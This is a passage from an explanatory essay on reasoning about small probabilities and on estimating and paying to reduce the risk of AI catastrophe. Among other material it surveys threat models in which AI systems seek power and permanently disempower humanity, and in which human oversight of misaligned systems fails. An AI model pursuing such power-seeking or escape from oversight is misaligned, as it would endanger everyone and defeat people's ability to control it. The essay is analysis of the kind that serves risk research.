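so extinction is better. For survival to be better, the chance of a happy future has to be above about 71%, compared with 50% for someone who maximises expected value. Aversion to risk therefore doesn't always favour extinction. It does so here because a miserable future is fairly likely and as bad as the happy one is good.

Pettigrew argues that morality requires us to be averse to risk. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* attributes a similar view to Buchak, that we should strongly avoid risk by default in moral choices, especially when they mainly affect future people, as with climate change. Many readers will take Pettigrew's result as a reason to reject the moral theory that leads to it. In another version of his paper, he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

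### Tarsney's middle position

Most of these examples compare a sure thing with a small probability, but Tarsney argues that real choices rarely take this form. A vote, for example, slightly raises a candidate's existing chance of winning. Likewise, a safety policy might reduce the risk of extinction from 50% to very slightly less. Extinction is then far too likely for tail discounting to exclude, so the policy has the same value as under ordinary expected value. To resist fanaticism in such cases, a rule would have to ignore small changes in probability, however likely the outcome already is.

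Tarsney shows that this makes your preferences circular. Suppose you always prefer an extra year of life for certain to avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a great loss. You will draw one of a thousand tickets, each good for 1,001 years of happy life. Someone offers to add a year to every ticket if you let him take 1,001 years off one of them. You accept, and he makes the same offer for each of the other tickets in turn. After a thousand trades, every ticket has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001, so you are now certain to get 1,000 years instead of 1,001. You preferred to make every trade, but you also prefer your original position to the final one.

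The only ways to avoid this are to accept circular preferences, deny that a sure better outcome is better than a sure worse one, or hold that some outcome is so good that nothing could improve it. Tarsney rejects all three. He concludes that rationality does not require people to refuse long shots in general, but not that it requires people to accept them.

He prefers the view that people may have no preference between a long shot and a sure benefit. He rejects the separate view that both fanatical and anti-fanatical preferences are permissible, because a full set of anti-fanatical preferences would still be circular. On his view, you can decide each case as it comes, as long as you treat your past choices as commitments. With the tickets, you could accept 999 trades but would then have to refuse the last.

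This prevents a certain loss, but it may not prevent a very likely one. After 999 trades, 999 of the tickets are good for only 999 years each, and the remaining one is good for 2,000. You have a 99.9% chance of getting two years less than you could have had for certain. Tarsney admits that going this far might be unreasonable, though he doesn't think it is obviously irrational. In the trolley case, his position allows you either to act on a one-in-a-trillion risk or to ignore it, so it gives little guidance on what to do.

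### Doing without a formal theory

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, draws a more radical conclusion from the devil's deals. He would give up the demand for a formal theory that covers every case rather than choose one of Beckstead and Thomas's three responses. People made rational decisions long before anyone invented decision theory. He compares decision theory to quantum mechanics and general relativity, which both work extremely well although physicists have not reconciled them. He thinks we can rationally disregard what the theory recommends below some vague level of improbability, but he declines to say where that level is.

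The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments that a theory doesn't have to be formal to face this problem. Anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or intransitive, whether or not they write down a rule. Schwitzgebel replied that he need not decide in advance. He said the devil's appearance would upset so many of his own beliefs that he can't say now what would be reasonable, or even whether someone who lived for 10⁵⁰⁰ years would still be him.

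That answer is reasonable for a hypothetical case like the devil's, but less satisfactory for a government that has to decide now whether to pay for protection against an unlikely disaster. Without even a rough threshold, officials could claim that decision theory had failed whenever they disliked its conclusions.

### Which risks can be dismissed?

The table applies the rules with definite numbers to the original choice between one certain death and a risk of 10¹⁶ deaths.

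| Rule | 10% risk | 0.1% risk | One-in-a-trillion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore outcomes or tails below one in 10,000 | Divert | Divert | Do not divert |
| Ignore outcomes or tails below one in 2 quadrillion | Divert | Divert | Divert |
| Cap losses at a billion deaths | Divert | Divert | Do not divert |
| Risk-weighted utility with r(q) = q² | Divert | Divert | Divert |

Tarsney would allow either choice for the one-in-a-trillion risk, and Schwitzgebel might disregard it. Both address probabilities far below 0.1%. None of these approaches gives a good reason to dismiss a 10% or 0.1% risk of extinction as too improbable. Pettigrew's argument might count against preventing extinction at any of these probabilities, but only because the future could be worse than extinction.

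It is harder to justify dismissing a policy just because it would reduce the risk only slightly. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) notes that most views that would rule out mainstream longtermist projects would also undermine the reasons for voting, wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors. But he also thinks it naive to claim that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

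## Is the probability of an AI catastrophe small, and can it be known?

The usual rules for ignoring small probabilities don't justify ignoring a 0.1% risk of extinction, so it matters whether the risk from AI is at least that high. Most published estimates are higher, but the estimates range from almost zero to near certainty, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes.

### Current estimates

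In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the figure "not unreasonable" on television.

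Hubinger's estimate is unusually strong because it concerns extinction within a short period. Other well-known estimates are broader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that some people mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of power.

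Surveys depend less on a few famous people. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that researchers answered four versions of it, and that the median was 5% for three and 10% for the other. So the result doesn't depend on one wording, but this doesn't show that AI researchers can foresee extinction.

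Estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. People who attend an event about existential risk are not typical, and a weaker form of the same selection may affect who completes a survey.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest large panel of AI experts, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. In the second case, the median expert puts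 the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. Neither AI figure is a forecast of extinction, and combining them would require an estimate of how fast AI will improve.

In a 2022 tournament, the same institute asked AI experts and superforecasters directly about extinction. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events, and they were far less worried than the AI experts. A follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

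| Who | When | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts (median) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI experts (median) | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
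| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills everyone | Next ten years | Over 10% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction is the lowest estimate here, but with 8 billion people alive, it still means about 30 million expected deaths. Anyone who treats AI like the mugger's threat in the Pascal story has to show that even the sceptics' estimates are far too high.

### Multiplying premises

Most people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe don't explain how they reached their number. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did explain his in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with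 power over people.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
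| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and by May 2022 had raised it to more than 10%. The method makes such changes easy to follow. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his other figures gets almost 10%.

The result is also very sensitive to the probability given to each premise. Six premises at 60% each give less than 5%, while six at 90% give 53%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. When judging later premises, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come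 true. For example, if AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, the next step might look much more likely than it does today. Catastrophe could also happen in a way the premises leave out, so Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. They describe four:

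- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful systems have goals that lead them to leave us alone.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that don't.

AI destroys humanity only if all four ways of surviving fail. Destruction here includes near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy, over the next few thousand years. If each way has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, while an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. A ninefold difference in confidence about each way of surviving therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in the estimated risk.

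Cappelen and colleagues think this is a problem for optimists, because a low total risk requires confidence at several points. To keep the risk at or below 5%, someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must also be at least 75% sure that humanity would survive if it did. They doubt that anyone can be so sure about the last two stories. Safety measures would have to keep working for thousands of years, and a system of oversight with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. That result depends heavily on the long period, so these figures are not comparable with a forecast for 2100.

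Uncertainty about the premises raises a further question. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when the plausible values of each premise span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate is 1.6%, and he thinks we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But that is compatible with a much higher probability of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 91%. The risk is then very probably 1%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is

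(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 91%) = 10%.

Anyone who has to choose at the switch before learning which world she is in should use the 10% probability. Bates's point supports research more than it supports relaxing, because learning which world it is would be extremely useful.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these probability estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they compare such estimates to a prediction that aliens will probably land within ten years, which nobody would act on without asking for the evidence. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

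The first way to estimate the probability is to count similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for AI, but we can't infer from any of them whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency. No such theory exists for technological progress and government policy.

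That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, even after months of trying to persuade one another. Their track records are little help in deciding whom to trust, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor show, ordinary forecasts hardly test the ability to estimate very small probabilities. A forecaster who knew every true probability but never said less than 1% could overestimate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet showing reliably that a forecaster who always gave the true probability was better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

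They also expect most of the errors to be overestimates. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives no chance to an event that then happens, but barely penalizes one who says 1% instead of one in a million.

Their conclusion concerns legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Governments should therefore, they say, choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

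Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. And if a policy should do some good when the risk is negligible, it should presumably also do some good when the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to ban something, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is low.

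Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* because they let us see who has predicted AI progress accurately. "A serious risk" could mean 1% to one official and 50% to another, which is a good reason to state a number. A forecaster who keeps misjudging how fast AI improves also deserves less trust about where it leads. But this doesn't answer the point about rare events, because success at predicting test scores is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

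### Doubt can raise an estimate or lower it

If the figures are unreliable, one should presumably adjust them, but it isn't obvious in which direction. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, argued in a 2011 blog post that we can't take such estimates literally when charities claim to do astonishing amounts of good for every dollar. He advised starting from what is normal for charities and moving towards the claim only as far as the evidence supports.

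The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose you start with a one-in-10,000 chance that a new technology will destroy humanity, and then hear an argument that the risk from AI is 10%. In powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹. If the argument is as reliable as your starting point, you should settle halfway between the exponents, at 10⁻²·⁵ or about 0.3%. If its likely error is twice as large as your starting point's, it gets a fifth of the weight, and you end up at 10⁻³·⁴, or about one in 2,500.

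An argument can even lose force as its claims grow. Suppose that you expect an action to achieve nothing, give or take 1 unit of good, and that someone's estimate of X units has a likely error of X. The adjusted estimate is then

X ÷ (1 + X²).

Karnofsky would not pay Pascal's mugger because you would expect half a unit from a claim of 1 unit, but only a hundredth of a unit from a claim of 100 units.

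For AI, the difficulty is choosing a starting point. Starting from the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of one in 10,000 puts the halfway point at about 2%. Some people would start much higher, because they compare humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds that comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will decide how to build AI. The dispute about where to start is therefore another form of Narayanan and Kapoor's problem of finding similar events. Karnofsky's own estimate of the risk from AI, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives as 50%, shows how little the method settles.

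Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew attention to the opposite error in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about the safety of particle colliders. When an argument implies that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the argument itself may be wrong. The probability of disaster is therefore

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

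Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their work contains a serious mistake. If the risk would be one in 1,000 given such a mistake, multiplying the two gives a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure they calculated, so almost all of the total risk comes from the possibility that they were wrong.

Physicists have faced this problem before. In 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. They found that the reaction would die out because it would lose energy faster than it produced it. But they added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. They were right about the atmosphere, but eight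 years later other American physicists badly underestimated a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They expected it to release about 6 megatons, and it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

No argument about AI is as exact as the one about nitrogen, so someone who puts the risk at 0.01% ought to allow for a considerable chance of error. If that estimate has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it is, the total risk is about 0.5%, roughly fifty times the original figure. The same chance of error has much less effect on a high estimate. If an argument puts the risk at 10%, and there would be no risk if it were wrong, the total falls only to 9%. You would have to be 99% sure that the argument fails to lower the total to 0.1%.

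Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers the hope that a superintelligent AI would discover objective moral truths and feel compelled to obey them. If it did, the standard argument for worrying about its goals might fail. Häggström is sceptical, but says that anyone who takes the hope seriously should lower their estimate of the risk in proportion, not set it to zero. He doesn't consider the remaining risk tiny, as his own estimate for the next hundred years was near 10% at the time.

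Both adjustments require judgment. Karnofsky's needs a starting point, and the one from Ord and his colleagues needs an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. Anyone free to choose that estimate could make almost any fear look serious. For AI, though, both adjustments tend to move extreme estimates towards the middle, and only very confident assumptions keep the result below 0.1%.

### How much evidence does a warning need?

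The philosopher Huw Price thinks people can decide whether to investigate a danger long before they agree on its probability. Price (2023) offers the title *Big Bang, Low Bar* as a slogan for risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments already follow a version of this rule. They examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than examining a healthy one. Criminal courts, by contrast, set a high bar for conviction, because they treat convicting an innocent person as the worse error.

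Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials said they were appalled by the advice, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a disaster risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. The engineers had no large set of trials to rely on either. Price says rough estimates are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

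He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. Whether AI deserves investigation is a separate question, and it would even under a less strict limit. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people is 8 million expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of research even if most of it found nothing.

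Price relies on experts to keep cranks out, and the *Challenger* engineers were ideal experts because they had worked on the part that failed. It is less obvious who the experts on extinction are. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that critics should challenge how it frames the question instead of arguing about percentages. Training a model doesn't make someone an authority on how governments would respond to a dangerous one. But the people who build these systems do know something about how well they can control them, and Price would say that is enough to justify looking further when the stakes are this high.

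His principle conflicts less with Narayanan and Kapoor's than it seems to. They ask how much evidence a state needs before it restricts people's freedom, while he asks how much it needs before it takes a danger seriously. Evidence too weak to justify restrictions may still justify investigating the danger.

### The total risk and the difference one decision makes

In the uncertain trolley, throwing the switch removes the whole danger, so p is both the probability of disaster and the amount by which the agent can reduce it. Almost nobody is in that position with AI. If a decision lowers the risk from p₀ to p₁, the rule should be to divert when

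(p₀ − p₁) × N > 1.

If the total risk is 10%, the population is 8 billion, and a donor's gift lowers the risk by "a billionth", that could mean two things. The probability could fall by one in a billion, from 0.1 to 0.099999999, or it could fall by a billionth of the 10%, which is a tenth as much.

| What happens | Fall in the probability | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody removes the whole danger | 10 percentage points | 800 million |
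| A government policy lowers it from 10% to 9% | 1 percentage point | 80 million |
| A donor lowers it by one in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| A donor removes a billionth of it | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.8 |

If giving means that one person will certainly die, perhaps because the money would otherwise have bought bed nets, the donor should give on the first reading but not on the second, even though the total risk is 10% on both. At GiveWell's old figure of about $5,000 per life saved, the gift does more good than bed nets only if it is less than $40,000 on the first reading, or less than $4,000 on the second. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would make even the smaller effect worth a million lives, but the case for giving would then depend on the distant future rather than on the 10% risk.

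People on both sides of the debate switch between the probability of a catastrophe and the amount an action would change it. A campaigner may cite a 10% risk of extinction to justify a project that would hardly change that risk. A critic may dismiss the subject as a bet on tiny probabilities when only the effect of a single donation is tiny. A government can't dismiss it for that reason if its policy would change the risk by a percentage point.

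The effect of a donor's gift on the risk is usually harder to estimate than the total risk. If her gift were certain to lower the risk by one in a billion, the expected benefit would be 8 lives. If there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk by that much and a 40% chance that it raises it by as much, the expected benefit is 1.6 lives. If the chances are reversed, the gift does more harm than good in expectation. She could not tell which is the case by learning that the total risk is 20% rather than 10%.

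Forecasts of the overall probability of catastrophe also include a guess about what people will do. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expected engineers to deflect it, forecasters might put the risk of extinction near zero, but the engineers would still have to do the work. Forecasters could at least estimate what the asteroid would do if nobody acted. AI has no such baseline, because there is no danger unless people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable partly for commercial reasons. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the probability of catastrophe under each possible policy may be more useful for decisions than a single overall figure. A government considering a pause would then need one estimate with the pause and one without, and both would have to account for what its rivals would do.

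## What would governments pay if only people alive today counted?

Once a government has estimated how much a policy would lower a risk, it has to decide how much the reduction is worth. Public agencies already do this for roads, factories and medicines, usually with cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with what people would pay for its benefits. Agencies can use this method without assuming how many people will be alive in a billion years.

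### The value of a statistical life

Agencies put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the idea with a group of 100,000 people. Each says how much they would pay to lower their risk of dying over the next year by one in 100,000. That would prevent one death in the group, on average. If the average answer were $142, the group would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and $14.2 million is the 2025 figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

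Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from what people do. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. The resulting figure isn't the price of a particular person's life, since hardly anyone would accept $14.2 million to die as the workman on the side track.

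If a policy lowers the risk of a catastrophe from p₀ to p₁, and the catastrophe would kill all N people in a country, the policy is worth its cost when

(p₀ − p₁) × N × value of a statistical life > cost.

The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) puts the American population at 341,784,857 in July 2025. Lowering everyone's risk of death by one in a thousand would save about 341,785 lives on average, and

341,785 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.85 trillion.

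The US government could justify spending $14,200 per person. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at just over $310 billion, so the total would be about 16% of one year's GDP. If the benefit came only after ten years, a discount rate of 3% a year would reduce the total to $3.6 trillion, and a rate of 7% would reduce it to about $2.5 trillion.

The calculation counts only Americans, who are about 4% of the people a global catastrophe would threaten. It is also unreliable for large risks. Researchers usually measure what people will pay to avoid risks of around one in 10,000. Scaling that up to a 10% risk gives $1.42 million per person, which is more than most people have.

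Governments also do not apply the method consistently. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the EPA will stop putting a money value on health when it sets limits on air pollution.

### Shulman and Thornley's case against overshooting

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they don't think longtermism is the right argument to put to a democracy. They say it "overshoots" because, if the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by people alive today would be justified by a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction.

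A government that followed this reasoning could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies, cut them off from everyone else and train the residents to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it.

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies most of what longtermists should want. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10%), nuclear war (5%) and engineered pandemics (3%) gives a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car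 accident.

They propose measures including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these measures together to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

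| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Value of the measures | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Value divided by a $400 billion cost | 1.6 | 20 |

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Counting only those people reduces the cautious figure to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

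The weakest assumption is how much the measures would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment restates the estimate without adding evidence for it.

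Pandemic prevention, which would receive most of the money, has better support than some of the other measures. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. On that basis, the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if nobody ever engineered a deadlier germ.

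AI safety has no similar record, but it accounts for at most $10 billion of the total. On the cautious values in the table, that sum is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Even the sceptical forecasters who put the risk from AI at 0.12% by 2100 could accept this spending, because if that risk were spread evenly over the period, the money would need to remove only about a tenth of one decade's share.

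Shulman and Thornley also claim that their policy would lower existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. The best measures are worth funding under either policy, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

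Refuges are an exception, because they would save few people alive today but might let humanity recover from a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year. They want longtermists to try to persuade people to pay more, but not to lobby for more spending than people would support.

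This is a sensible compromise if cheap measures are enough. Some people think that only a halt to AI development would be enough, and a halt could cost far more than $400 billion. It could still pass a cost-benefit test. If a halt lowered the risk by a full percentage point, it would be worth $48.5 trillion by the simple multiplication, more than a year of American GDP. When the risk is high enough, the interests of people alive today can also justify sacrifices that voters would resist.

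### Jones's estimates for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones limits how much people can pay by accounting for what they give up. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of GDP responding to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the average American's share of annual GDP.

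In his model, a person has income y and spends x of it on reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of, say, ten years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV,

where u is the benefit of consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life and β discounts the future. Each extra dollar of consumption is worth less than the one before, so spending hurts more as it rises. Spending also achieves less as it rises, and part of the risk remains whatever people spend.

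Jones assumes a baseline risk of 1% and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. With no weight given to future generations, the best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
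| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk from 0% to 2%. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was to spend nothing, because the risk was too low or spending did too little to reduce it. Raising the maximum risk to 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

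These results look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The formula appears to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption instead of ten.

The case for spending depends heavily on how much safety the money buys. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $310 billion, or 1% of GDP, removes about 0.7% of the removable risk and saves about 11,800 American lives on average. Those lives are worth $118 billion, so the spending isn't worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same spending is worth $590 billion, well above its cost.

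Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can lower the risk. They expect $400 billion to lower it by 0.1 percentage points, while Jones's baseline implies about a twentieth of that reduction. The comparison is rough because most of their proposed spending would go towards preventing pandemics. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk from AI, and that number matters at least as much as the value assigned to a life.

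A risk can be large enough to take seriously but still not justify spending. If the risk is 0.1% and Jones's other assumptions hold, spending a full year's GDP lowers it by only 0.025 percentage points. That reduction is worth $2,500 per person but costs $85,000. A government in that position should look for cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

### The dismal theorem

Jones gives every outcome a definite probability and a finite cost, as do Shulman and Thornley. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when people don't know how bad the worst outcomes could be. His main example was climate change, but he also included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of comparable catastrophes.

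Weitzman wanted to know how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in the future. If future consumption is C and today's is 1, the answer is

β × the average of C⁻ᵑ,

where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.

If consumption growth follows a bell curve and we know the curve's width, extreme losses are so improbable that they hardly affect the average. But we can only estimate the width from a limited record, and it might be larger than we think. Allowing for this produces a distribution with a "fat tail", in which probability falls much more slowly as losses grow.

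Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption is half as likely as the one before. An extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much at each step, so each step adds 50 times as much to the average as the last, and the sum has no limit. In Weitzman's model, the probabilities eventually fall even more slowly. He called the result the dismal theorem, and it holds for any finite record.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed that people die if consumption falls below some minimum, and linked that minimum to something like the value of a statistical life. But the answer then depends on how much survival is worth, which nobody knows. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth 100 times annual consumption, people should give up a third of their consumption to prevent the catastrophe, but if it is worth 1,000 times, they should give up 83%.

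Weitzman concluded that the less we know about the probability of an extreme disaster, the more important it is not to ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor reach almost the opposite conclusion from the same kind of ignorance.

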